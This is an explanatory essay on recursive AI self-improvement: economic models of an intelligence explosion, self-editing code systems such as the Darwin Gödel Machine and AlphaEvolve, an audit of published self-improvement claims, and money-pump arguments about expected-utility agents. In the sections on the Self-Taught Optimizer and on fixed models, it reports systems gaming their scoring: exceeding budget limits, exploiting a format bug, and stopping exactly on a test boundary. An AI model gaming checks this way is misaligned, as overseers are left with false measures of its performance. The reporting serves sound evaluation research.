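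He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1. When he drew the inputs at random from the ranges in the published evidence, both did in 49 per cent of draws, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. His measure of efficiency concerns running models, while the one in the table above concerns training them. In both calculations, the growth rate of efficiency determines the result, and published estimates of that rate differ widely.

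*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also considers how much progress would speed up as soon as AI took over the research, and how far software could improve before it reached its limits. The threshold doesn't settle either question. An r well above 1 would matter less if software were already close to its limits.

### What could hold the loop back

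Elasticities can fall as a process goes on. Suppose training a model requires two kinds of computation whose costs add up, so that overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If A₁ and A₂ are both 1, A is 0.5. Suppose AI is very good at improving the second kind and raises A₂ to 100, while A₁ stays at 1. A rises only to 0.99. The hundredfold improvement in one part has only roughly doubled A, and further work on that part would add almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and while it lasts, measured progress could look just like the start of an explosion. A low ceiling has the same effect. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

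They report some evidence of this from a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found speedups cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly.

Computing power for experiments could also run short. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether AI companies can replace that computing power with more thinking, which depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one easier, in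 which case human researchers could have set one off by themselves.

Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024, as wages rose relative to the price of computing. Their basic model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means chips and researchers are good substitutes. They then considered the possibility that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's best model. In that case, a company with ten times the computing power and models ten times larger can run no more full-size experiments than before. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero means that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

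Neither result is secure, because the data consist of 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Still, the two results show that the answer depends mainly on how large an experiment has to be to be informative. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If AI researchers can test most new ideas on such small models, the basic model is closer to the truth.

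Another possibility is that the algorithms themselves help only on larger computers. An earlier study found that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by removing modern improvements from small models, separately and together. The improvements they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature still left the total below a hundredfold.

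They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend to 2023 training budgets gives a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold from all the innovations they considered. Two changes account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The extrapolation is long, since their largest transformer had about 29 million parameters, but the experiments themselves showed the gap widening.

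If this is right, a company that stopped buying chips would also lose much of its algorithmic progress. The result also casts doubt on the left-hand column of the table above. A series of ever larger modern transformers appears to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no yearly improvement when compared with a plainer transformer. An estimate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless the reader knows which algorithm was used for comparison.

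Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large models, but offer another explanation. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If computing power were fixed, researchers or an AI might search for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

Eth and Davidson make a similar argument, adding that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Training time need not be a barrier either. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. The company would have to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training, which slows the acceleration. After allowing for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson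 lower their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. That range includes both a fizzle and an explosion, so their argument is a stronger reason to take an explosion seriously than to expect one.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

So far C has been a single number, which assumes that an AI that gets better at writing training code gets equally better at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues split C into narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, and broad capability, which produces economic output. Only narrow capability appears in the condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate.

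For broad capability to accelerate too, algorithmic gains must keep carrying over to it. Suppose the total elasticity for algorithms is 1.2, but each 1 per cent rise in efficiency weakens the carry-over to broad capability by 0.3 per cent. The total for broad capability is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so algorithms would improve faster and faster while growth in broad capability slowed. This could happen if broad skills depend on data that better algorithms cannot supply, such as the results of treatments that take years to work.

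Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. They expect faster progress where a computer can easily check the answer, as in software and mathematics, and slower progress in messier fields. Late 2026 fits this expectation, with hundreds of new mathematical results and little visible effect on productivity. But the same pattern would appear without any feedback loop if AI were simply better at mathematics than at other work.

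A narrow acceleration could spread to other fields if, for example, an AI that only optimises algorithms discovered a way for models to learn new tasks from very few examples. People who wait for GDP to rise before they believe in an acceleration could therefore miss its narrow first stage.

### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold in another way. His reproduction number is the strength of the feedback that reaches the next AI system, divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. It works like the k that Yudkowsky took from nuclear reactors. When it is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, they fade.

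Unlike Yudkowsky, Burtsev breaks the reproduction number into parts. One is the fraction of AI's potential help that survives review, testing and training. In one of his scenarios, the potential feedback is 3, half of it survives, and progress gets harder at a rate of 2, so the reproduction number is 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75. As the AI improves, more of its work survives and the number rises just above 1. Then the remaining ideas become too hard, and the number falls below 1 again. Amplification can therefore be temporary, although the capability gained in the meantime remains.

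Spending more on research speeds up progress, but in his basic model it does not change the reproduction number, because it speeds up the feedback and the exhaustion of easy ideas equally. Progress can therefore be fast without amplifying itself, and a process that has just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary progress for some time. METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but this does not show by itself which side of the threshold the company is on. The length of a development cycle also limits how fast improvements can compound. If the reproduction number is 2, the effect of an improvement can double at most once per cycle, however many researchers and chips the company adds.

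The model also applies to groups of companies. If two companies' improvements each have a reproduction number of 0.7 internally, and each company also passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other, their combined reproduction number is 1.1. Together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Hanson expected such leaks to stop any one project from pulling far ahead. Burtsev's result is compatible with that, but it means that leaks could also start an explosion that no single company would have produced.

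Burtsev chose his numbers to illustrate the possibilities and did not estimate them from data. The 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues' calibration is a rough estimate of nearly the same ratio.

### Messiness with a direction

With these models, we can say where most kinds of mess enter the formula and whether they help or hinder self-improvement, which is what Yudkowsky had asked Ngo to do. Slow human review weakens the link from capability to research, and so does a shortage of experiments if Whitfill and Wu's second result is right. Cunningham and colleagues show that revenue spent on more chips helps self-improvement by adding further feedback loops. They leave these loops out of their calibration, partly because they take longer to act. A company that failed the test on their figures could therefore still accelerate by reinvesting what its AI earns.

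This supports Ngo and Yudkowsky equally. Ngo was right that the simple idea of an AI improving itself leaves out factors that decide the outcome, since the same idea leads to opposite forecasts when the total is 0.9 and when it is 1.1. Yudkowsky was right that the idea still applies once real-world complications are included, because the formula still describes feedback. Neither could have settled the matter by argument, since it depends on the sizes of opposing effects.

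The formal version relies on estimates of the return to research from years when people did nearly all the work, and these may not hold once AI does. Yudkowsky raised this objection to Hanson's growth economics in 2008. Cunningham and colleagues call the link from capability to research effort the hardest of their three quantities to measure. They suggest a randomised trial to measure how much productivity rises with capability. A company could, for instance, give some researchers a newer model and others an older one, then compare how much research each group completes.

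## Programs that rewrite their own code

Small programs that edit their own code are the existing systems most similar to the seed AI that Yudkowsky described in 2001. Researchers can measure how much a newer version of such a program helped by repeating the run with an older version, because a full run may take only a couple of weeks. No company can easily repeat a year of research with an older model to make the same comparison.

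The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the theoretical ancestor of these programs, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would increase its expected utility. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version was feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived. The newer systems test each change instead of proving that it will help, because the effect depends on details that nobody can formalise. For example, a tool for running tests may help one coding agent and confuse another.

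### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver, which sends a language model a piece of code and the function that scores it, collects several rewritten versions and returns the highest-scoring one. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. If I₀ is the first improver, the next is I₁ = I₀(I₀), followed by I₂ = I₁(I₁). An improver's score is the average result it gets when it improves solutions to an ordinary programming problem.

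For most of the experiments, that problem was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label showing whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of 1s, but some labels are wrong. A solution has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the model, average scores on fresh puzzles rose over the first three rounds. One of the improved versions also beat the original improver on five other problems without further changes. On 3SAT, a standard logic problem, it scored 75 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the original.

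The same procedure lowered average scores with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, though the decline was more gradual with Mixtral. GPT-3.5 had started ahead of GPT-4, with a score of 65 per cent to 61 per cent, but only 12 per cent of its 25 runs produced a gain of at least 3 per cent. Some of GPT-3.5's edits, such as randomly replacing text in a few lines, did little harm to a short puzzle solution but damaged the longer code of the improver, which the next round then had to start from.

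The experiment also shows why a fair comparison needs a fixed budget. The improver was supposed to limit its calls to the model and the scoring function. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the limits, programs that exceeded them got better scores, so the procedure selected those programs. In another case, a program returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring function gave it an accuracy of more than 1,000 per cent.

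### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to coding agents. They began with one simple agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could run commands and could edit files only by replacing them whole. This agent was the first entry in an archive, and each later round went through four steps.

First, a selection rule picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring. An agent that solves half its test tasks is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves a fifth, if neither has working offspring. Once the better agent has nine working offspring and the other still has none, their chances are about equal.

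Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then edits its own code to make that improvement. Finally, the new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Its score affects only how often it becomes a parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A human engineer might have made the same useful changes. The agents learned to view and replace parts of a file, to make several attempts at a task and to have a model choose the best one.

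Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The Polyglot figures here come from a sample of 50 tasks, so they differ from the scores on the full benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
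| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most informative about recursion. In that version, the original agent made all the edits, so improvements to the agents could not improve later edits. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full version, in which the agents edited themselves. But a full run cost about $22,000, against about $10,000 for this version, so some of the 11-point difference may be due to the extra spending.

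The agents could not change the benchmark or the rule for picking parents, and the models that powered them were not retrained. The choice of model could matter as much as all the self-editing. During the Polyglot tests the agents ran on a smaller model, o3-mini. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the starting agent instead, its score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 32.0 per cent, which was slightly higher than the score reached through 80 rounds of self-editing. The evolved Polyglot agent scored only 33.3 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evolved code helped much more on SWE-bench, where the starting agent solved 19 per cent of the tasks with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

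### AlphaEvolve and the models underneath

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does affect the models it runs on, though only slightly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an evolutionary system. It keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to alter some of the better ones, and ranks the results with a scoring function that the user usually supplies. AlphaEvolve works on whatever program the user gives it, and some users at Google gave it parts of the system that trains Gemini, the family of language models AlphaEvolve runs on.

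Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve sped up one routine for multiplying matrices by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The routine must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, another common routine in transformers, by up to 32.5 per cent. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve's better way of scheduling tasks recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. People chose these targets, and VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* notes that chip designers checked one of AlphaEvolve's hardware changes before adopting it.

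A 1 per cent saving is valuable to a company with Google's computing bills, but it is very weak feedback. If Google had spent the saving on a larger training run, the trend Cunningham and colleagues used would predict a gain of less than a tenth of a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is too little to make the next Gemini noticeably better at finding further savings. The larger benefit may be to the engineers, since Google DeepMind says that work on such routines now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

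### A test for recursive gain

A better program is not necessarily better at making improvements. GPT-3.5 started with the higher score on the bit puzzle but was worse at making improvements. Researchers can test this by giving the old and new versions the same starting program and the same resources, then comparing how much each improves it.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) formalizes this test. A round of improvement shows positive recursive gain if the system helped to produce its successor and the successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work and information. Recursive improvement requires such gains in every generation of a chain.

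Improvements must be comparable, so Sunehag measures each one relative to the system that made it. If the target were fixed at 51 per cent, the successor to an agent that scores 50 per cent may need very little work to reach it simply because it already scores 50.9. Sunehag also shows that the work needed for an improvement of a given size cannot keep falling forever. If the improvement first takes 100 steps, that number can fall at most 99 times, since each fall removes at least one step and at least one must remain. A longer chain of recursive gains has to include larger improvements or allow more information.

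*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a 2026 robotics review by Han, Luo and colleagues, turns a similar distinction into four levels of evidence. A robot that learns to grasp objects can illustrate the levels.

| Level | What the evidence shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The system adapts during one task, then resets | The robot adjusts its grip after a slip |
| L1 | It keeps an improvement that helps with later tasks | The robot grasps better from then on |
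| L2 | It changes how it learns and uses the new method later | The robot changes which failures it practises on |
| L3 | The new method produces larger gains from the same start with the same resources | Robots trained with the new method end up grasping better |

By these criteria, a faster routine from AlphaEvolve is an L1 improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine reaches L2, because the agents that make the edits are themselves products of earlier edits. Some evidence also points towards L3, since 51.3 per cent of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made every edit. But the two versions were editing different parent agents, and the full system cost more to run. The Self-Taught Optimizer compared its improvers from the same starting solutions, so its results with GPT-4 are evidence for L3.

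Other classifications are based on what a system changes and where its feedback comes from. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists outputs, models, the code around a model, the environment and the improver itself as possible targets. Feedback may come from people, the results of actions, AI judges, or criteria that change as the system learns. Chen and colleagues' survey ranks types of feedback, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and finds that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the feedback ranks higher. This helps explain why so many successes are in programming, where a computer can check the result by running it.

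### An audit of the claims

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, checked how often researchers test what they claim. They searched a public preprint server for papers with "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), or a close variant, in the title or abstract. They found 173 posted by 17 October 2026, 106 of them since the start of September. They kept the 114 that ran and evaluated a self-improving system, excluding surveys, pure theory and other papers that did not. In 90 of the 114, the researchers described their own system as RSI.

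Most of the 90 studies tested the final product, but only 60 per cent tested it on tasks that had not been used to choose it. Reusing the same tasks can exaggerate the improvement, because picking the best of many noisy scores creates an apparent gain. Suppose a system has a true success rate of 20 per cent and tries 99 changes that make no difference. If the errors in the scores are independent, a procedure that accepts any change that scores higher than the current version will accept about four of them on average. On a 60-task test, the system will seem to improve by about 13 percentage points. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain is too large to come mainly from this effect, and its SWE-bench agent also did better on Polyglot, which was not used to develop it.

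Only 22 per cent of the studies ran the whole process at least twice and tested the results independently, so readers cannot tell whether the results of the others came from a reliable method or from luck.

The evidence was weakest on whether the improver itself had improved. Researchers in 26 studies claimed that their system had become better at making improvements. Of these studies, 23 included a related comparison, and the new process did better in 22. But only four studies compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with equal budgets. Another three used identical starting points but did not report equal budgets. Seven compared a system whose improver could change with one whose improver was frozen, as Zhang and colleagues did.

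A frozen comparison can mislead because the two systems soon have different programs to improve. For example, two programs might both score zero, one with a deep flaw and the other with a simple bug. Any improver will raise the first program's score only a little and the second's a lot. If the older improver is given the first program and the newer improver the second, the newer one will look better even if the two are equally good. Matching the programs' starting scores would not prevent this, since both start at zero.

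An AI assistant did the audit's first round of classification. An independent person then classified a random sample, and a third reader sided with that person in 174 of the 177 cases where the two disagreed. In the corrected sample, only 45 per cent of the self-described RSI studies used properly separate test tasks, so the 60 per cent figure is probably too high. The count of four is more reliable, because a separate person classified every improver comparison without seeing the earlier results.

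"RSI" in a paper's title is usually best read as a claim about a better product, at L1 or L2, until the researchers report a comparison from the same starting point. The other improvers may have gotten better, but the tests that would show it are missing.

### Systems that pass

One of the four studies that passed is the Self-Taught Optimizer, and the other three describe systems from 2026. MetaRSI has the clearest result. It compared two copies of one system, one improved by the original improver and the other by an updated improver. With the same budget, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. In a similar test of Sivia, a learned method for updating an agent's skills beat the initial method on the same skill.

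The evidence for the third system, MASS, is less convincing. A single model acts as the agent, the judge and the optimiser, and one of the two outside judges is a model that also generated the practice tasks. MASS improved according to the judges but stayed flat on two benchmarks scored by running the code. If the judges miss the same errors as the system, their scores can rise without any real improvement.

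Another system, AIDE², discovered an agent that its developers tested against one designed by human engineers. Each agent acted as the improver in three runs from the same starting point. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers called the result inconclusive. Matching the engineers' improver is an achievement, but the result gives no sign that the discovered agent would cause improvement to accelerate.

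These comparisons show at most that one improver is better than another. For the process to compound, the advantage would have to grow over several generations. In ECG-RSI, which revises how it produces training data, successive gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank over three rounds from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38. The final scores can't rule out that its improver was still getting better while the remaining errors became harder to fix.

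### How far a fixed model can go

MetaRSI and the Self-Taught Optimizer support the basic concept of RSI, that a system can change its own method of improvement and then make larger improvements with the same resources. These newer programs get further than EURISKO did in the 1980s, partly because every edit draws on a language model's extensive knowledge of programming. That fits Lenat's view that EURISKO had too little knowledge, though GPT-4 may also have more of the insight that Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked.

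The same experiments provide little evidence about an intelligence explosion. When the model is fixed, better code around it can only make better use of abilities the model already has. Such a system resembles Yudkowsky's compiler that runs out of time, which improves somewhat on a second pass but approaches a limit. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits their system, and they leave open whether more than 80 rounds would have brought further gains. Good and Yudkowsky were writing about far more capable machines, so the 30-point gain does not show whether they were right, and neither would a plateau.

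When Zelikman and colleagues reported their positive results in 2023, they also wrote that their system was not full RSI because the language model stayed the same. Defenders of RSI therefore did not invent this restriction to explain away a failure.

Some of the disappointing results had causes other than the fixed model. GPT-3.5's bad edits damaged the tool that made the next edits, and a system that retrained its own model could damage its successor in the same way. Such a system would also still need a reliable way to score its changes. In one robotics project that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, the system accepted a series of changes that had passed their tests, yet it never completed its target task in 123 rounds. It had learned to stop exactly on the boundary of the zone that the test counted as a success. The simple picture of RSI assumes that a system can tell which of its changes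 are improvements, and in all these projects that depended on someone getting the test right.

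## The money-pump argument that capable agents maximise expected utility

The main case for the consequentialism abstraction is mathematical. If an agent's choices are inconsistent, someone can lead it into a guaranteed loss. A sufficiently capable agent would avoid such losses, so it would choose as if it were maximising expected utility. If this argument works, people can predict something about advanced AI before anyone builds it, whatever the training method.

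### How a money pump works

Suppose a collector prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay a little more than a dollar for each improvement. The collector owns A. A dealer offers C in exchange for A and a dollar, then B in exchange for C and a dollar, then A in exchange for B and a dollar. The collector accepts all three offers and ends up owning A again, but with three dollars less. The collector's preferences have not changed, so the dealer can repeat the trades, making $300 after a hundred rounds.

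No set of scores could describe these preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A.

A collector who knew about all three offers in advance would stop after the first swap. Taking the second would lead to the third, and the collector would end up with A, three dollars poorer, when they would rather have C. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is a book-length defence of the method, accepts that foresight defeats the standard pump, but he describes another that works even against someone with foresight.

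This time the dealer first asks for a dollar to go away and leave the collector with A. If the collector refuses, the dealer will offer B in exchange for A at no charge, and if the collector refuses that too, C in exchange for A at no charge. The collector reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would choose C over A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the collector would choose B. Refusing to pay means ending up with B, and the collector prefers A, even with a dollar less. So the collector pays, although refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

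### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

An agent can avoid cyclic preferences and still not maximise expected utility. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
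- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same chance of something else does not change which is better. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. No outcome is so bad that even the tiniest risk of it outweighs everything else.

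An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Utilities are derived from an agent's choices. A tester who did not know the utilities of the delivery van described earlier could gradually raise the risk of a jam and find that the van switches from the motorway to the back road at about 13.3 per cent. If an on-time delivery counts as 1 and a spoiled load as 0, a slightly late delivery must be worth about 0.867. Doubling all the utilities, or adding 100 to each, would not change any choice.

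Money pumps are supposed to give a reason to think that capable agents satisfy the axioms. The theorem itself does not show that any real agent does, and it does not involve money or exploitation.

### Yudkowsky's route to advanced AI

Yudkowsky set out this reasoning in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He starts with a money pump for pizza toppings, then imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Suppose the administrator buys a $1 million liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three. The machine would have saved two more lives and left $900,000 to spend. To avoid this kind of waste, the administrator must act as if each life had the same price, even if he finds the idea offensive and never thinks of a figure.

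A version of the Allais paradox, a famous experiment on human choice, adds probabilities to the argument. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means that u($1m) is greater than 0.9 × u($5m). The second means that 0.5 × u($1m) is less than 0.45 × u($5m), and doubling both sides contradicts the first.

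Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump. A switch selects either A, a certain $1 million, or B, a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, and starts at A. A coin toss will decide whether the player gets the selected option or nothing. Before the toss, the player has a 50 per cent chance of $1 million but would rather have a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the player wins the toss, they now prefer the certain $1 million and pay another penny to move the switch back to A.

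According to Yudkowsky, a large family of theorems implies that any agent that does not visibly waste what it wants will behave as if it had consistent probabilities and utilities. He argues that we are unlikely to catch a machine much more intelligent than us wasting what it wants by going in circles, so it should look to us at least approximately like an expected-utility maximiser. He cautions that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, and that his examples are intuitive arguments rather than proofs.

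The philosopher Adam Bales examined this kind of argument in his 2025 paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?* Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper explains that we can use the argument to predict how AI will behave only if AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what expected-utility maximisers do. Bales concludes that the simple argument fails, but thinks the way it fails is a useful guide to modelling advanced AI.

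### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah attacked the link between utility and prediction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He showed that every possible pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function, provided that the function may depend on the whole history of what has happened. For a history h and an action a,

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

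A robot that twitches left, left and then right, and does nothing else, perfectly maximises a function U that gives one point for each step at which the action matches what the robot would have done. It scores 3, while any other sequence differs in at least one step and scores 2 or less. If some other action could earn extra points by keeping the robot running for longer, U can be adjusted to give 0 at every step after a departure.

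The same trick works for the collector. If the history in which the collector swaps paintings three times and pays three dollars has a utility of 1, and every other history has a utility of 0, then the collector got exactly what they wanted. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the everyday example of a traveller who pays an airline and ends up back at home. The airline has not money-pumped the traveller, because the traveller wanted the trip.

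Calling an agent an expected-utility maximiser therefore rules out no behaviour until we know what its utility function can depend on. The twitching robot maximises expected utility but has no use for power or resources. Shah did not conclude that dangerous agents are unlikely. He thought people would probably build AI systems that pursue goals, but he pointed out that the mathematics does not establish this prediction about what they will build.

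The usual reply is that the argument does rule out some behaviour if utility is defined over resources or states of the world. If the collector cares only about which painting and how much money they end up with, no utility function fits the cycle, and paying three dollars to get A back is a loss under any utility function that increases with money. Gustafsson defends a similar restriction, treating two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could prefer one to the other, and argues that it is irrational to care whether one could have kept A for free.

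A comment under Shah's post applies the reply to machine learning, arguing that training that grades systems on their results will weed out those that go in circles, so strange preferences about histories would not survive. This is probably true of any waste that lowers the grade. But the prediction is then based on what developers reward, and the theorem only helps describe the outcome.

Restricting utility to resources can also exclude too much. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will...*, a post on the same forum, points out that an agent can value its own actions as well as its profits and, in theory, be just as competitive. For example, a trading program could place a large negative value on deceiving a client. Its preferences would be consistent, so nobody could pump money out of it, but it would pass up some deals that a pure profit-seeker would take. The delivery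 van that left its off switch alone because it put a negative value on tampering was also coherent.

AI Impacts defends the weaker claim that coherence arguments reveal a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. An agent whose preferences conflict will keep losing things it cares about, which gives it a reason to resolve the conflict. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, another of the group's pages, notes that this pressure can affect only entities that have preferences their own choices might thwart. The strength of the pressure also varies. For example, a collector with circular preferences loses nothing if no dealer ever offers to trade.

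### Agents with gaps in their preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that writers on AI safety cite and found none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk a needless loss.

Dutch book arguments, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, are about losses, but they concern beliefs. Someone who gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 70 per cent chance of tails would pay up to $1.30 for two tickets, one paying $1 on heads and the other $1 on tails, which are certain to pay $1 between them. That is a good reason to have consistent probabilities, but it places no limits on preferences. The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky thought was the real argument, does connect expected utility to avoiding inferior policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences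 are complete and transitive.

Thornley doubts completeness. A person who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone who cannot decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Such gaps are everywhere in ordinary life, according to Bales, Cohen and Handfield in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, yet the standard theory provides no guidance for people who have them.

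A woman is choosing between three jobs. Job A is dull and pays $60,000, A-minus is the same job at $59,000, and Job B is fascinating and pays $40,000. She prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between A and B or between A-minus and B. No utility function fits these preferences, because B would need the same utility as both A and A-minus, which would make A and A-minus equal.

She seems vulnerable to a money pump. She holds an offer of A, and a recruiter invites her to swap it for B and then B for A-minus. She has no objection to either swap, but if she accepts both, she ends up with the same job at $1,000 less.

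Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. She turned down A when she took B. A-minus is worse than A, so she refuses it and keeps B, which she does not consider worse than A. Refusing does not leave her with something she likes less, because she had no preference between B and A-minus.

Thornley proves that the policy never makes an agent choose against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent moves on from a choice only if at least one later option is no worse than anything it is giving up. Because its strict preferences are transitive, any option it prefers to that one is also no worse than anything it gave up. The policy therefore never forbids the option the agent likes best.

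If completeness fails, Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms would be undermined too, because their money pumps all assume it. He also acknowledges that his argument for continuity is only almost a money pump.

Gustafsson's defence of completeness relies on the principle that a rational choice depends only on the options still available, which he calls decision-tree separability. Suppose another woman was offered B first and never had A. She may swap B for A-minus, while the woman who gave up A will not. If the principle is correct, their past offers should make no difference, because both are choosing between the same two jobs. Gustafsson uses the principle to build a stronger money pump in which the agent's preferences force it to take the loss.

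Thornley answers that a forecast about AI must assume that advanced AI systems would in practice ignore the options they have turned down, not just that a rational agent should. Such systems have a good reason not to ignore them, since remembering them protects against loss. This is a convincing reply to the forecast, even if Gustafsson is right about rationality. But a commenter pointed out that this protection requires memory, so a system that forgets earlier offers cannot follow the policy.

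The same question about the past arises for independence. *On The Independence Axiom*, a post from March 2026, argues that an agent can drop this axiom without becoming irrational or exploitable. In Yudkowsky's pump, the player loses the second penny by changing their mind after the coin lands. A player who had decided beforehand to leave the switch at B would pay one penny and keep the gamble they wanted. The post draws on updateless decision theory, in which an agent roughly follows the plan that looked best before it learned anything new, and suggests that the most stable agents may violate independence. Gustafsson argues against escaping money pumps by sticking to a plan. Much of the disagreement over both axioms is thus about whether a capable agent will let earlier choices and plans affect what it does now, which the theorems do not settle.

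### Whether the gaps would close

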